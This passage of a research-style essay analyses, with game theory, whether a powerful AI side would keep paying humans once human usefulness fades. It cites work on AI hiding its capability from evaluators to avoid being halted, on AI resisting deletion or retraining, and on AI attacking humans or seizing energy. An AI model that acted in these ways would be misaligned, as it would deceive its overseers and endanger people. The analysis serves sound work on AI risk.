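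Wolitzky describes the same pattern in large populations where people learn of cheating only from their own dealings. Anyone who meets a cheat starts cheating too, and the breakdown spreads until it reaches the original offender. Whatever the population's size, a player who is patient enough won't cheat, but however patient the player is, cheating becomes worthwhile if the population is large enough. Wolitzky adds that this problem is less severe than it sounds, because the breakdown spreads exponentially at first.

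Humans trying to organise a withdrawal might face a similar delay. If one person discovered a breach and everyone who knew told one new person each period, the news would reach eight billion people in 33 periods. Even if the surplus fell in proportion to the number who had withdrawn, the limit at s = 10 and δ = 0.95 would be only about 1.9. People would learn of a missed public dividend much faster, but they might not learn of a quiet fraud any sooner.

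### Dealing with a faster party

AI agents can act much faster than humans can check what they have done, but speed alone changes little in the formula. If periods are days instead of years, L is larger but δ is closer to 1, and the two changes cancel out. The result depends on how heavily the AI side discounts the time that humans take to notice.

A δ close to 1 can still mean steep discounting if rounds are short. In Salib and Goldstein's example, trade was worth more than an attack if δ was at least 0.9994 per round. At 1,000 rounds a day, a δ of 0.9994 makes gains a day away count for only 55 percent as much as gains now. If humans took a week to notice a breach, the losses that followed would count for about 1.5 percent of their full value, so the AI side would pay at most 1.5 percent of the surplus.

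A fast party may also have good reason to discount heavily. Suppose the AI side can invest what it keeps in more machines and double the investment's value within a year. A unit next year is then worth half a unit today. If the surplus is 10 a year and discovery takes three years, the largest transfer would be 1.25, compared with about 8.6 at a yearly δ of 0.95. A period of rapid growth is therefore a bad time for humans to rely on slow audits.

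Random checks would help a little. If humans have a one in ten chance of discovering a breach in each period, discovery takes ten periods on average, as in the earlier example. The limit is about 6.6 instead of 6.0, because the AI side loses more when humans discover a breach early than it gains when they discover one late. Payment in advance would do better. If the AI side has to pay at the start of each period, before humans cooperate, it loses the surplus as soon as it stops paying. The limit becomes t ≤ s, however impatient the AI side is, and humans don't need to audit it. Advance payment doesn't help humans who have no cooperation to offer.

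Humans may also notice a breach without knowing who was responsible. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) shows that the theorem can still hold when players see only a noisy public result instead of each other's actions. Its main condition is that a breach by one player must leave different statistical evidence from a breach by another. Suppose humans and the AI side share a harvest that depends on work from both. If the harvest is equally likely to look poor whether humans have been lazy or the AI side has skimmed some of it, neither side can tell who cheated.

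The same problem arises when several AI systems act through people. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) models a few AI providers that each advise many clients. The providers see what clients did, but not whose advice each client followed. In one example, the clients are planners, burglars and drivers who have taken part in robberies. Each of three providers advises 80 percent of the clients in one role and 10 percent in each of the other two. Under the agreement, planners blame burglars, burglars blame drivers, and drivers blame planners, so everyone goes free. If the share of burglars who blame planners is 1 percent too high, one of the providers has broken the agreement to seek a reward for its clients, but it could be any of the three.

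Shaki and colleagues solve this by having the providers inspect one another in turn. The provider under inspection makes test moves at random times unknown to the others. If another provider cheats during a test, the combined change is too large for the inspected provider to have caused alone, so the inspected provider is cleared and the inspection moves on. If nothing clears it and departures from the agreement are too frequent, the others punish it for a fixed time. The result is theoretical and assumes that clients do as they are told. It also holds only approximately, because a provider might still gain a little by cheating. Each provider must still expect more than its minmax payoff, so even a very good method of finding the culprit works only if there is a surplus.

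Humans could also be wrong about the surplus. Mohseni considers an AI that humans would halt if they knew how capable it was. If highly capable AIs are not too common, such an AI will hide its capability whenever it expects to gain more by continuing to run than it loses by hiding, allowing for the chance that an evaluation catches it. Even an AI that cares about humans will do this if it values continuing to run. If the AI side could hide its independence in the same way, humans might be relying on a threat to withdraw that no longer mattered.

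### What the result assumes

The limit of zero at s = 0 follows from assumptions that may not hold. The calculation treats s as constant, so it doesn't cover a surplus that shrinks over time. It also assumes that humans can punish only by withdrawing. If they could also do damage, the AI side's minmax payoff would fall below A, and the AI side might pay to avoid the damage even if it gained nothing from human work.

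The game also has only two players. With three or more, a player whose cooperation the AI side still needed could withdraw it on humans' behalf. That player might not want to, since withdrawing would normally mean giving up something of their own.

Finally, the AI side places no value on human welfare. If it instead valued each unit humans received at half a unit of its own, paying t would have a net cost of only t/2, and the limit would double to 2δs. At s = 1 and δ = 0.95, it would pay up to 1.9, which is more than humans contribute. At s = 0, the limit would still be zero, because each unit paid would cost the AI side a net half unit and bring nothing in return. It would pay without a surplus only if it valued a unit in human hands at least as much as one in its own. That might be true of the first few units, which keep people alive, even if not of later ones.

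## When the end of usefulness is foreseen

The limit t ≤ δs assumes that humans stay equally useful forever. If AI keeps improving, both sides may expect human usefulness to end, and that expectation can stop payments long before the end arrives. The effect depends on whether usefulness ends on a known date, on an unknown date, or gradually.

### A known last date

Suppose both sides know that humans will stop being useful after year 10. Until then A = 100 and s = 10, as before, but humans now have to put in effort worth 1 a year to cooperate. The AI side has promised them 5 a year, which would leave them better off by 4 a year.

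To see whether the promise holds, start from the last year and work backwards.

- **Year 10.** Once humans have done their work, the AI side holds 110 and will never need them again, so it keeps everything. Humans expect this and don't spend 1 on work that nobody will pay for.
- **Year 9.** Humans will stay away in year 10 whatever happens now. The AI side therefore loses nothing by missing the payment in year 9, and humans don't work in year 9 either.
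- **Year 8.** Humans will stay away in years 9 and 10 whatever happens now, so again the AI side has no reason to pay and humans have no reason to work.

The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so humans never start work, even though ten years of cooperation would have made the two sides 90 better off in total. Game theorists call this unravelling. Patience doesn't prevent it, and neither does a later end date, because moving the last year a thousand years away only adds steps to the reasoning. Payment in advance helped against slow audits, but it doesn't help here. In year 10 humans would take the money and not work, so the AI side wouldn't pay them, and the agreement would unravel from the human side instead.

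A well-known version is the chainstore paradox, which *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) uses to introduce games with a fixed number of rounds. A chain with shops in twenty towns might hope to scare off rivals by starting a price war with the first one. In the twentieth town it has no later rivals to scare, so it won't fight there. Fighting in the nineteenth town would therefore deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town.

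In experiments, people often cooperate for most of a game with a known end and start cheating only near the finish. The economist Ariel Rubinstein has argued that players treat even a short game with a fixed end as if it were endless. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, find his reasons hard to follow. They think the behaviour is better explained by models in which players are unsure about each other or settle for a good enough result. Either explanation would give humans some hope of being paid until close to the end, but AI agents that calculate more exactly than people might stop paying sooner.

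### When a known end does not matter

Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that cooperation can survive a known end date in some games. Under weak conditions, a long enough game has subgame-perfect equilibria whose average payoffs come close to any feasible and individually rational outcome. Their theorem applies when the single-period game has several equilibria that give each player different payoffs. The players can then agree to finish with a good equilibrium if everyone has cooperated and a bad one otherwise.

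The running example has this feature if humans lose nothing by cooperating. In year 10 they get 0 whether or not they work, so either choice is an equilibrium, but the AI side gets 110 if they work and 100 if they don't. Humans can therefore promise to work for free in year 10 if the AI side has always paid, and not to work otherwise. If the AI side missed its year 9 payment, it would lose 10 a year later, which is worth 9.5 in year 9 at δ = 0.95. It will therefore pay up to 9.5 in year 9 and in each earlier year, the same limit as in the endless game.

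Strictly, this example falls outside the 1985 theorem because humans get 0 in both year-10 equilibria. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, extended the result to cases where players come to have more than one possible payoff one after another. Here the AI side has two possible payoffs in year 10, which gives it a reason to pay in year 9, so humans have two possible payoffs over the last two years.

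This protection is fragile. If cooperating lowers humans' payoff by even 0.01, they won't work for free in year 10, and cooperation in the earlier years unravels too. The threat is also open to renegotiation, a joint move to a different equilibrium that the players prefer. If the AI side missed a payment in year 9, it could offer humans a small gift in advance to work in year 10 anyway. Humans would be better off accepting, and if the AI side expected them to accept, the threat wouldn't deter it. Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, studied which equilibria survive this kind of bargaining. As the game gets longer, the surviving payoffs approach either a single outcome or a connected set of outcomes in which neither player could gain without the other losing.

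In their 1998 paper, Benoît and Krishna treat every repeated game as a finite game followed by an "end-game". Players can cooperate in the finite part if they have enough to lose in the end-game, which requires the end-game to have more than one equilibrium. The years after humans become dispensable are a very long end-game. But if humans can only withdraw, its only equilibrium payoffs are 100 for the AI side and 0 for humans. The AI side can't lose anything in those years, so nothing that happens then gives it a reason to pay humans earlier.

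### An uncertain date

Nobody knows when AI will stop needing people, and that uncertainty helps to keep payments going. Suppose that after each period there is a chance p that human usefulness ends for good. An AI side that misses a payment still saves t at once. It loses s − t in the next period only if humans are still useful then, which has a probability of 1 − p, and it loses s − t in the period after that with a probability of (1 − p)². Each further period therefore reduces the weight of the loss by a factor of δ(1 − p) instead of δ, and the earlier limit of δs becomes

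t ≤ δ(1 − p)s.

With δ = 0.95, p = 0.1 and s = 10, the limit is 8.55, compared with 9.5 if usefulness never ends. (Here p covers the chance that usefulness ends, so δ covers only the other reasons for discounting.)

If p is 0.1, humans stay useful for ten periods on average. When they were certain to be useful for exactly ten periods and cooperating cost them 1, they got nothing. With the same cost but an uncertain end date, any payment between 1 and 8.55 can hold, because the AI side always has a good chance of needing humans again in the next period.

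The formula covers payments only while humans remain useful. Suppose the AI side promises 5 a period for life, as a wage now and a pension later. It will pay the wage, since 5 is below 8.55. Once humans are no longer useful, s is 0, and the AI side has no reason to pay the pension. Humans who work for years expecting both will receive only the wage.

Humans could ask for more while they are useful and save the difference. If they received 8.55 a period, they could spend 5 and save 3.55, or 35.5 over ten periods before interest. But savings held as shares or bank balances that the AI side could cancel are no safer than the pension. Savings help only if humans hold them in a form that the AI side can't take or doesn't want.

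The chance of the end may also rise over time, as it would if each new generation of AI took over more work. Benoît and Krishna give an example in which two players each get 2 a period if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. A player who cheats a cooperator gets x, and the victim loses 3. The discount factor, which they note can also represent the chance that the game continues, starts close to 1 and falls towards one half, where all future cooperation is worth 2 today. If x is 5, cheating gains 3, so cooperation must eventually fail. Because the players foresee this, they can never cooperate, even at the start, when they are very patient. If x is 4, cheating gains only 2, and the players can sustain any feasible and individually rational outcome if the discount factor falls slowly enough.

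In the running example, where working costs humans 1, cooperation would unravel in the same way if both sides knew that p would reach 0.9 and stay there. The AI side would then pay at most 0.95, which is less than the cost of working. A low chance today that human usefulness will end therefore won't keep payments going if both sides expect a much higher chance later.

### A gradual decline

Human usefulness could also fade. Suppose the surplus is multiplied by g each period, so that with g = 0.8 it falls by a fifth. If humans receive a fixed share k of whatever surplus remains, an AI side that misses a payment saves ks now and loses (1 − k) of each later surplus. The later surpluses are gs, g²s and so on, so the AI side pays if

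ks ≤ (1 − k)s × δg / (1 − δg),

which simplifies to

k ≤ δg.

At δ = 0.95 and g = 0.8, humans can hold at most 0.76 of the surplus.

| Period | Surplus | Most that humans can hold | Does a fixed payment of 5 hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7.6 | Yes |
| 2 | 8 | 6.1 | Yes |
| 3 | 6.4 | 4.9 | No |
| 6 | 3.3 | 2.5 | No |
| 11 | 1.1 | 0.8 | No |

A share of 0.76 is large, but after ten periods the surplus being shared has fallen to 11 percent of its original size. A fixed payment of 5 does worse, because the AI side would stop paying it in period 3, when humans still add 6.4. Another payment would secure only the next period's surplus of 5.12, which is worth 4.86 in period 3, less than the payment itself. Payment would therefore stop while human work still added more than it earned, so humans who wait until it adds less to worry about their income will be too late.

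The calculation also assumes that cooperating costs humans nothing, or that the cost shrinks along with the surplus. If the cost stays at 1, human work adds only 0.86 by period 12 and is no longer worth doing. Both sides can work out that date in advance, so cooperation fails from the start.

If cooperation is free, humans could try to get paid early. The declining payments in the table are worth 31.7 in today's terms if they continue indefinitely. The AI side would be just as willing to pay all 31.7 in period 1 and nothing afterwards, provided humans kept cooperating. A large early payment has the same weakness as savings but gives humans more time to turn it into something they can keep.

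### Why the declining side may act early

Humans who expect to lose their bargaining position might act before they lose it. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why two sides might fight even though a peaceful deal would be better for both. One reason is that the side growing stronger can't credibly promise to honour today's terms later. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes this problem for a side that is weak now but will soon be strong. To avoid a fight, it must promise its opponent at least as much as the opponent could secure by fighting now. If power shifts far and fast enough, the rising side will want to break that promise, and the opponent, expecting this, fights before the shift happens.

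A numerical example shows how a rapid shift in power can lead to war. Suppose humans and the AI side have 100 to divide in each of eleven rounds. A war would destroy a fifth of everything, and the winner would keep the rest for good. In round 1 each side has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth 440 to each. From round 2 onwards the AI side would win nine times out of ten, so it could insist on at least 72 in each round, leaving humans at most 28. Even if the AI side gave humans the entire 100 in round 1, peace would bring them at most 380, less than the 440 they could expect from fighting immediately.

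A binding promise would avoid the war. If humans were guaranteed 45 in every round, they would get 495 in total and the AI side 605, and both would be better off than if they fought. But in round 2 the AI side could expect 720 from a war over the remaining rounds and only 550 from keeping the promise.

If the human chance of winning instead fell by one percentage point a round, a war in round 2 would still be worth 392 to humans. The AI side would then have to give them only 48 in round 1 to make waiting worthwhile, and it has 100 to offer.

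Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this theory to AI systems that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He gives three reasons to expect a large shift in power: more data and computing make AI systems predictably better, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may increasingly improve themselves. He considers sudden jumps among the most dangerous shifts, citing Fearon's finding that rational parties may be able to bargain their way through a gradual one. AI systems might also attack first if they expected humans to attack.

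Goldstein also worries about deals that would themselves shift power. Humans might want AI systems to accept an off-switch, while the AI systems might want the right to improve themselves. He sees no obvious compromise, because even limited self-improvement gives the AI side more power. That may be too pessimistic. On Fearon's account, bargaining can handle small shifts in power, so it could handle limited self-improvement if humans can check that each step is limited.

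His analysis doesn't cover AI systems that are far stronger than humans. He compares that situation to people stepping on anthills, where the stronger side loses almost nothing in a conflict. The danger of early action is therefore limited to the period before humans become powerless. An early attack would also have to end the AI side's rise, since delaying it would leave humans with the same decision a few years later.

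The commitment problem can cause losses even without fighting. Suppose humans have a skill that the AI side lacks, and teaching it would raise what the AI side makes alone from 100 to 150. The two sides currently make 110 together, of which humans get 5 and the AI side gets 105. If humans taught the skill and received 10 a period afterwards, both sides would be better off, since the AI side would keep 140. But once the AI side has the skill, s is 0 and nothing makes it pay the 10. Humans who expect this will refuse to teach, and the two sides together will make 40 less every period than they could have.

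A promise would solve the problem if it still bound the AI side after the skill was transferred and humans could be sure of that beforehand. Mohseni reaches the same conclusion about humans who can halt AI development. If no such promise is available, Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and how much AI systems can improve one another.

### Teaching a replacement slowly

Humans might also teach the skill a little at a time and collect payment along the way. Garicano and Rayo (2017), in *Relational knowledge transfers*, studied a similar problem, in which an expert trains a novice who has no money to pay and can leave at any time with whatever they have learned. If the expert teaches everything at once, the novice leaves and the expert earns nothing.

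The expert profits most from a long apprenticeship. The expert first teaches the novice for free, until the novice can produce 1/e (about 37 percent) of what a fully trained person would. After that, the novice hands over everything they produce in exchange for more teaching. They stay because the knowledge they have yet to receive is worth more to them than the output they give up.

The 2013 working paper by Garicano and Rayo gives formulas for how long the apprenticeship lasts. If a fully trained novice produces 10 per period and the discount factor δ is 0.95, the expert's best apprenticeship lasts about twenty periods and earns the expert a present value of around 72. Teaching everything in two periods would earn 9.5. Apprenticeships are longer when the players are more patient, lasting about a hundred periods at δ = 0.99, and the longer training wastes more of what the novice could have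 produced. The expert teaches even more slowly if the novice will later compete with the expert for customers.

Slow teaching can therefore give humans an income for much longer than a quick handover. The income still ends, because the trained novice keeps all its output and the expert has nothing left to sell. The working paper includes one exception, which is that the novice keeps paying rent after training if its knowledge is worth more when combined with something the expert controls, such as a factory or trademark. A novice who makes 10 a period with the factory and 7 without it would pay up to 3 a period indefinitely, as long as the expert could actually refuse access.

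Unlike Garicano and Rayo's novice, an AI side may have plenty of money. In the working paper, a novice who can afford it buys all the knowledge at once, at a price equal to everything the knowledge will ever produce. In this example that price is 200, which an AI side making 100 a period on its own could save in two periods. Humans would get a good price, but they would then have to protect a large sum instead of a stream of payments.

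In Garicano and Rayo's model, the expert controls exactly how much the novice learns, but AI systems might learn without human consent. They learn partly from text that people have already published and from records of people at work, so humans may not be able to slow the transfer of knowledge by refusing to teach.

Competition between humans makes slow teaching harder to sustain. Garicano and Rayo consider a market with equal numbers of experts and novices, in which each expert can train only one novice. Several outcomes are stable. In the best one for novices, every expert teaches everything immediately and earns nothing. In the best one for experts, they earn as much as they would from a novice with no money in a market without competition, at least when training takes no more than two periods. Novices with some money learn faster than they would from an expert with no rivals.

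The limit of one novice per expert helps protect experts in that market, but it wouldn't apply to AI. One human could teach one system, and the system's developers could copy what it learned to all the others. Suppose a thousand engineers share a skill worth 200 to the AI side. If they sold it together, they could get up to 0.2 each. Any one of them could do better by selling it alone for 5, and another could undercut that price by asking for 1. Whoever made the sale, the rest would get nothing. They could agree not to sell separately, but that agreement would need enforcing too. If one engineer broke it, the others would gain nothing by withdrawing from the AI side, which would already have the skill. Engineers who each know something different are in a stronger position, since nobody can undercut them.

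Garicano and Rayo have since studied how AI affects the training of humans by other humans. Trainees often do routine work in exchange for training. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano gives the example of law firms that bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract reviews. AI can now do much of this work. In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) compare the output of a fully trained person with that of a trainee who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the fully trained person produces more than e (about 2.7) times as much, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. If the ratio is lower, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end it.

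For example, if an expert using AI produces 30 and AI alone produces 10, the ratio is 3, and training remains worthwhile. If AI alone improves to 12 and the expert doesn't improve, the ratio falls to 2.5. But AI can also make experts more productive, and Rayo describes a race between the two effects in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026). If the output of AI alone grows faster than that of experts using it, he expects human knowledge to start disappearing. The surplus in the running example could then shrink faster than it would from AI's improvement alone, because fewer people would learn the skills that AI still lacked.

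### The end of the middle ground

Richard White's history *The Middle Ground* (1991) describes a relationship that depended on mutual need. Between 1650 and 1815, Native nations around the Great Lakes, such as the Ottawa, Potawatomi and Miami, dealt first with the French, then with the British and finally with the United States. White calls the shared customs that developed while each side needed the other and neither could get its way by force "the middle ground".

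The French wanted furs, and they needed Native allies against the Iroquois and the British. Their allies wanted trade goods, weapons and someone to settle disputes among them. The allies called the French governor Onontio and addressed him as a father. The French expected a father to give orders, but their allies expected him to give generously and not to command. In practice the governor handed out presents and mediated quarrels. The two sides also worked out compromises over killings, because French law required that a killer be executed, while Native custom allowed the killer's relatives to compensate the victim's family.

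In this report's terms, the presents were the transfer, and the furs and military help were the surplus. The French kept giving presents even when the western trade lost money, because losing their allies would have exposed their colony to the British.

After the British conquered Canada in 1760, they no longer had a French rival there. Their commander, Jeffrey Amherst, cut back the presents to Native peoples and restricted supplies of gunpowder. In 1763 a coalition that included the Ottawa leader Pontiac went to war and captured most of the British forts in the region. The British then resumed giving presents and mediating. Amherst had been partly right that Britain needed its Native neighbours less, but he had overlooked the damage they could do.

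After the American Revolution, the British again wanted Native allies, this time against the United States. How much Britain supported Native nations depended on how much it needed them. In 1794, when American troops defeated a Native force at Fallen Timbers, the nearby British garrison shut its gates to the retreating warriors to avoid a war with the Americans. Britain fought alongside Native nations in the War of 1812. At the peace talks it demanded a separate Native territory, then dropped the demand. The treaty required the United States to restore the rights and possessions that Native nations had held in 1811, but Britain did not enforce this. By then the British wanted peace, and American settlers wanted land more than furs or alliances.

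The usefulness of Native nations rose and fell with the rivalries between empires. Jeremy Adelman and Stephen Aron argued in 1999 that these rivalries gave Native peoples much of their room for manoeuvre, which they lost when the rivalries ended. The war of 1763 looks like an example of a declining side acting early, but Gregory Evans Dowd, in *War under Heaven* (2002), puts more weight on the British refusal to treat Native peoples with respect.

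Other historians think White made Native nations seem too dependent on Europeans. White describes many of the peoples around the lakes as refugees from Iroquois attacks who rebuilt their world with French help. Heidi Bohaker replied in 2006 that their kinship networks had survived the attacks and continued to organise their politics. Kathleen DuVal, in *The Native Ground* (2006), studied the Arkansas River valley, where Native nations were strong enough to set the terms and had little need for a middle ground. Michael Witgen, in *An Infinity of Nations* (2012), argues that Native peoples still controlled much of the country west of the lakes well into the nineteenth century. If he is right, their security there came mostly from their control of the land, which lasted decades after the empires stopped competing for their help.

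## What humans might still supply

The French kept giving presents to their Native allies because they wanted furs and military help. They had no cheaper way to get the furs, and they couldn't force warriors to fight for them. Likewise, anything humans might offer in future would give the AI side a reason to keep an agreement only if the AI side would lose it by breaking the agreement and couldn't get it elsewhere or take it. A skill that no machine can match meets this condition if people can refuse to use it, but a field that AI agents can occupy does not.

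### Trade instead of attack

Salib and Goldstein make the most detailed argument that trade could protect humans. They start with a conflict in which humans and AI systems each choose once whether to attack the other side or leave it alone. For humans, attacking includes shutting down an AI system or retraining it to have different goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI side alone |
|---|---|---|
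| AI side attacks | AI side: 1,000; humans: 1,000 | AI side: 5,000; humans: 0 |
| AI side leaves humans alone | AI side: 0; humans: 5,000 | AI side: 3,000; humans: 3,000 |

Attacking gets the AI side 1,000 instead of 0 if humans attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they hold back. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if both had held back.

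The numbers are invented, but Salib and Goldstein give reasons for their order. An AI company would rather run a system that shares 80 percent of its goals than one that shares 40 percent, and the law lets it delete the worse one. A system that expects deletion has a reason to resist, and if it does, it can expect the police and the government to side with its owner. Limited attacks invite retaliation, so each side has a reason to make its attack decisive.

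One possible remedy is a law that protects AI systems from deletion but still lets owners put them to work. In one example, an AI side that obeys gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI side obeys because fighting back would bring it only 1,000. But this peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides would have only 3,999 to share. The AI side would still need more than 1,000 to obey, so humans would get less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone, but if they left it alone, it would attack.

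Salib and Goldstein also doubt that humans would honour such a law for long, because whatever it gives AI systems comes out of what humans would otherwise have. The same reasoning applies to a human claim when the joint surplus s is zero, because every unit humans receive is then one the AI side would otherwise keep.

Trade avoids this problem because it creates something new to share. If an AI system had the right to make contracts, own property and sue, it could design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Courts could enforce a deal of that size, and the AI system could keep what it earned. As in the earlier calculation, each side gains 3 per round, so after 1,667 rounds each has gained more from trade than the 5,000 an attack would bring.

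This count relies on the model's assumption that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. A real attacker would probably keep its earnings and take the 5,000 as well, so its choice would depend on how much trade lies ahead. An AI side that had already traded for 1,667 rounds but expected only ten more would gain 5,000 by attacking and 30 by trading.

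The same assumption affects a shorter example in the paper's appendix, where each of three rounds of trade brings 4 and an attack brings 10. Trading in all three rounds brings 12, which is more than the attack brings. But if an attacker could keep the 8 it earned in the first two rounds, attacking in the third would bring its total to 18.

Salib and Goldstein say that their result requires a game with no fixed last round, but it also depends on how long the game is likely to last. Trade beats attack only if the discount factor δ is at least 0.9994 per round, which allows at most a 0.06 percent chance per round that humans become useless. Even an AI side with no other reason to discount the future would therefore have to expect humans to stay useful for at least another 1,667 rounds on average.

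In *44*, a podcast interview, Filan asked Salib what happens if humans eventually have nothing to trade. Salib answered that both sides need to believe profitable trade could continue indefinitely. He suggested using the period of trade to shape what comes later. For example, AI systems might accept rules that slow AI progress in return for keeping their legal rights. That could keep humans useful for longer, but only if the AI systems couldn't break the rules once they had grown rich from trade.

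Peace isn't certain even when trade is worth more than attack. If the AI side expects humans to attack, it does better to attack too, getting 1,000 instead of 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all do their part. Suppose the AI side thinks humans are as likely to attack as to trade. Attacking then brings it 3,000 on average. To match that with a 50% chance of trade, all future trade must be worth at least 6,000, which takes 2,000 rounds instead of 1,667. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights early, while doing so is still a sacrifice and a believable sign that they intend to trade.

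Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But all of this evidence comes from people who could still gain from trading with each other.

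The proposal is meant for AI systems of moderate power, which Salib and Goldstein define as roughly human-level, with a wide margin either way. Humans can control weaker systems without offering them anything. The strongest systems could defeat humans with almost no losses or risk, and legal rights would not change their behavior. Systems in between could be harmed by a conflict and could gain from trade.

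Humans own the world's computers today, and AI systems could trade for them, but the gains from this trade may run out. Salib and Goldstein point out that trade in resources lasts only until the resources have reached whoever values them most. After that, humans are safe only if their work is still worth buying.

### Comparative advantage

Work can be worth buying even from someone who is worse at everything, as long as they have a comparative advantage in it, meaning that they give up less than others do by performing it. Suppose the AI side wants new machine designs and needs equipment repairs, and designs can serve as payment.

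| | Designs in a day | Or repairs in a day | Cost of one repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of computing | 10 | 10 | 1 design |
| One person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 designs |

The unit of computing is better at both tasks, but it gives up one design for every repair it makes, while a person gives up only a fifth of a design. Any price between 0.2 and 1 design per repair therefore benefits both sides. At a price of 0.6, a person makes five repairs and earns 3 designs, instead of the 1 they could have made alone. This frees half a unit of computing to make 5 more designs, which leaves the AI side with 2 after paying the worker. The joint surplus from this worker is 4 designs a day.

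Salib and Goldstein explain why an AI system might always have a better use for its computing than work people can do by imagining one whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. There are infinitely many primes, so it never runs out of valuable work. Any computing it uses to look after its own servers is unavailable for finding primes, so it hires people to look after them, and it gains more from hiring them as it gets better at finding primes.

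In the example above, whether a better AI needs people more depends on which task it improves at. If it improved only at design, so that a unit of computing could make 20 designs a day, a person's five repairs would free enough computing for 10 designs instead of 5. If it became twice as good at both tasks, five repairs would still free enough for 5 designs, and the worker would be worth the same as before. If it improved only at repairs and could do 50 a day, five repairs would free enough for only 1 design. The person could make that design alone, so there would be nothing to gain from trade. We therefore can't tell from general progress in AI whether human work is becoming more or less valuable to it.

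### Scarce computing and scarce land

The example so far has assumed that the amount of computing is fixed. This assumption is central to Smith's (2024) argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He claims only that well-paid human jobs might last however good AI becomes, if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting humans. That could be a shortage of computing power, since people don't need AI chips to stay alive, or legal limits on the energy and land available to data centres.

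The price of more computing limits human pay, as in Restrepo's result that a worker is worth the computing they save. Suppose an extra unit of computing costs the AI side 4 designs a day, and half a unit can do five repairs. The AI side then won't pay a person more than 2 designs for those repairs. If the cost of a unit falls to 2 designs a day, it will pay at most 1. The person could make that much alone, so they gain nothing from trading and trade stops.

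*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that Smith's argument relies on simplifying assumptions that fail far from the conditions economists had in mind. One such assumption is that the number of workers is fixed. In David Ricardo's example, England traded cloth for Portuguese wine but couldn't manufacture more English workers when demand for cloth was high, whereas an AI side can manufacture more AI labour if it has the materials.

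Smith himself makes an exception for materials that humans also need. Suppose the power that keeps one person fed and warm could instead run one unit of computing, which produces 10 designs. The person's repairs free only half a unit, worth 5 designs, so the AI side would do better without the person, whatever the wage. Salib and Goldstein agree that an AI system short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let humans starve. A commenter on the forum post *AGI will not make labor worthless* concluded that humans might then have a comparative advantage only in theory.

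A rough calculation suggests that this exception could matter, because the land used to feed one person could power a lot of computing. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. If solar panels on that land averaged 5 watts per square metre, a modest figure for a solar farm, they would supply 10 kilowatts, about what a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws at full load. Whether eight chips would do more valuable work than one person depends on the task, and the calculation leaves out the cost of the chips.

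Smith's legal limits on data centres would keep food and power available for humans as long as the limits held. But the AI side would be better off building on the farmland if it could break the limits, so this agreement would also need enforcing.

Salib and Goldstein hope that more capable AI will help here. An AI system short of energy might build fusion reactors, leaving chips as the main shortage. But it might also learn to build chip factories quickly, which would make energy and land the main shortages again. Nobody can predict which input will stay scarce, so Smith's condition could hold for a decade and then fail.

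### A gain too small to live on

Even without competition for land and energy, a trade that benefits both sides may pay a person too little to live on. In the original example, the AI side would pay at most 5 designs for a day's repairs, so a person whose food and shelter cost 6 designs a day couldn't survive on the trade.

*Why I'm worried about job loss* argues that comparative advantage doesn't predict wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains. In their interview, Filan raised the problem of wages below subsistence with Salib, who agreed that it could happen. If there are far more workers than jobs, they may bid their pay down to almost nothing. Suppose the AI side needs five million repairs a day, enough work for a million people, and eight billion people want the jobs. Competition would push the price towards 0.2 designs per repair, and each worker would earn only the 1 design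 a day they could have made alone.

Dealing with people also takes resources. Filan suggested that AI systems might design server racks so intricate that explaining how to clean them would take more effort than cleaning them. If instructing a person and checking their work took 0.3 units of computing a day, the AI side would lose 3 designs. The most it would give for the work would fall from 5 designs to 2, and a slightly harder task would end the trade.

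There are also reasons to expect higher incomes. Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems to pay well for work that keeps valuable computers running, possibly with medical discoveries that are cheap for them to make and valuable to humans. People could also keep working for one another where AI is too expensive for them to hire. As automated goods get cheaper, people may spend a larger share of their income on services that still need human labour, as happened when farming and manufacturing became more productive.

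These possibilities depend on the cost of living. If AI made food and housing so cheap that a person could live on half a design a day, even the lowest wage in the example would be enough. AI could probably make medicine and machinery that cheap. But the price of land and energy might rise if AI systems needed them too, and people need both.

### Other things humans might offer

Some goods, such as paintings or live performances, are valuable because a human made them. These goods support trade among humans, but the AI side loses something when they disappear only if AI agents also care that a human made them. Salib and Goldstein mention that AI systems trained on human writing might come to prefer human work for its own sake, though they call the idea speculative.

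An AI side that wanted human work could also try to force people to do it. The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea argued in 1984 that force works better for tasks that need effort than for tasks that need care. An overseer can tell more easily whether someone is digging than whether a craftsman is being careful. People who repair delicate equipment are therefore better protected from force than people who carry loads. Surveillance could weaken that protection by letting AI agents watch a worker's every movement.

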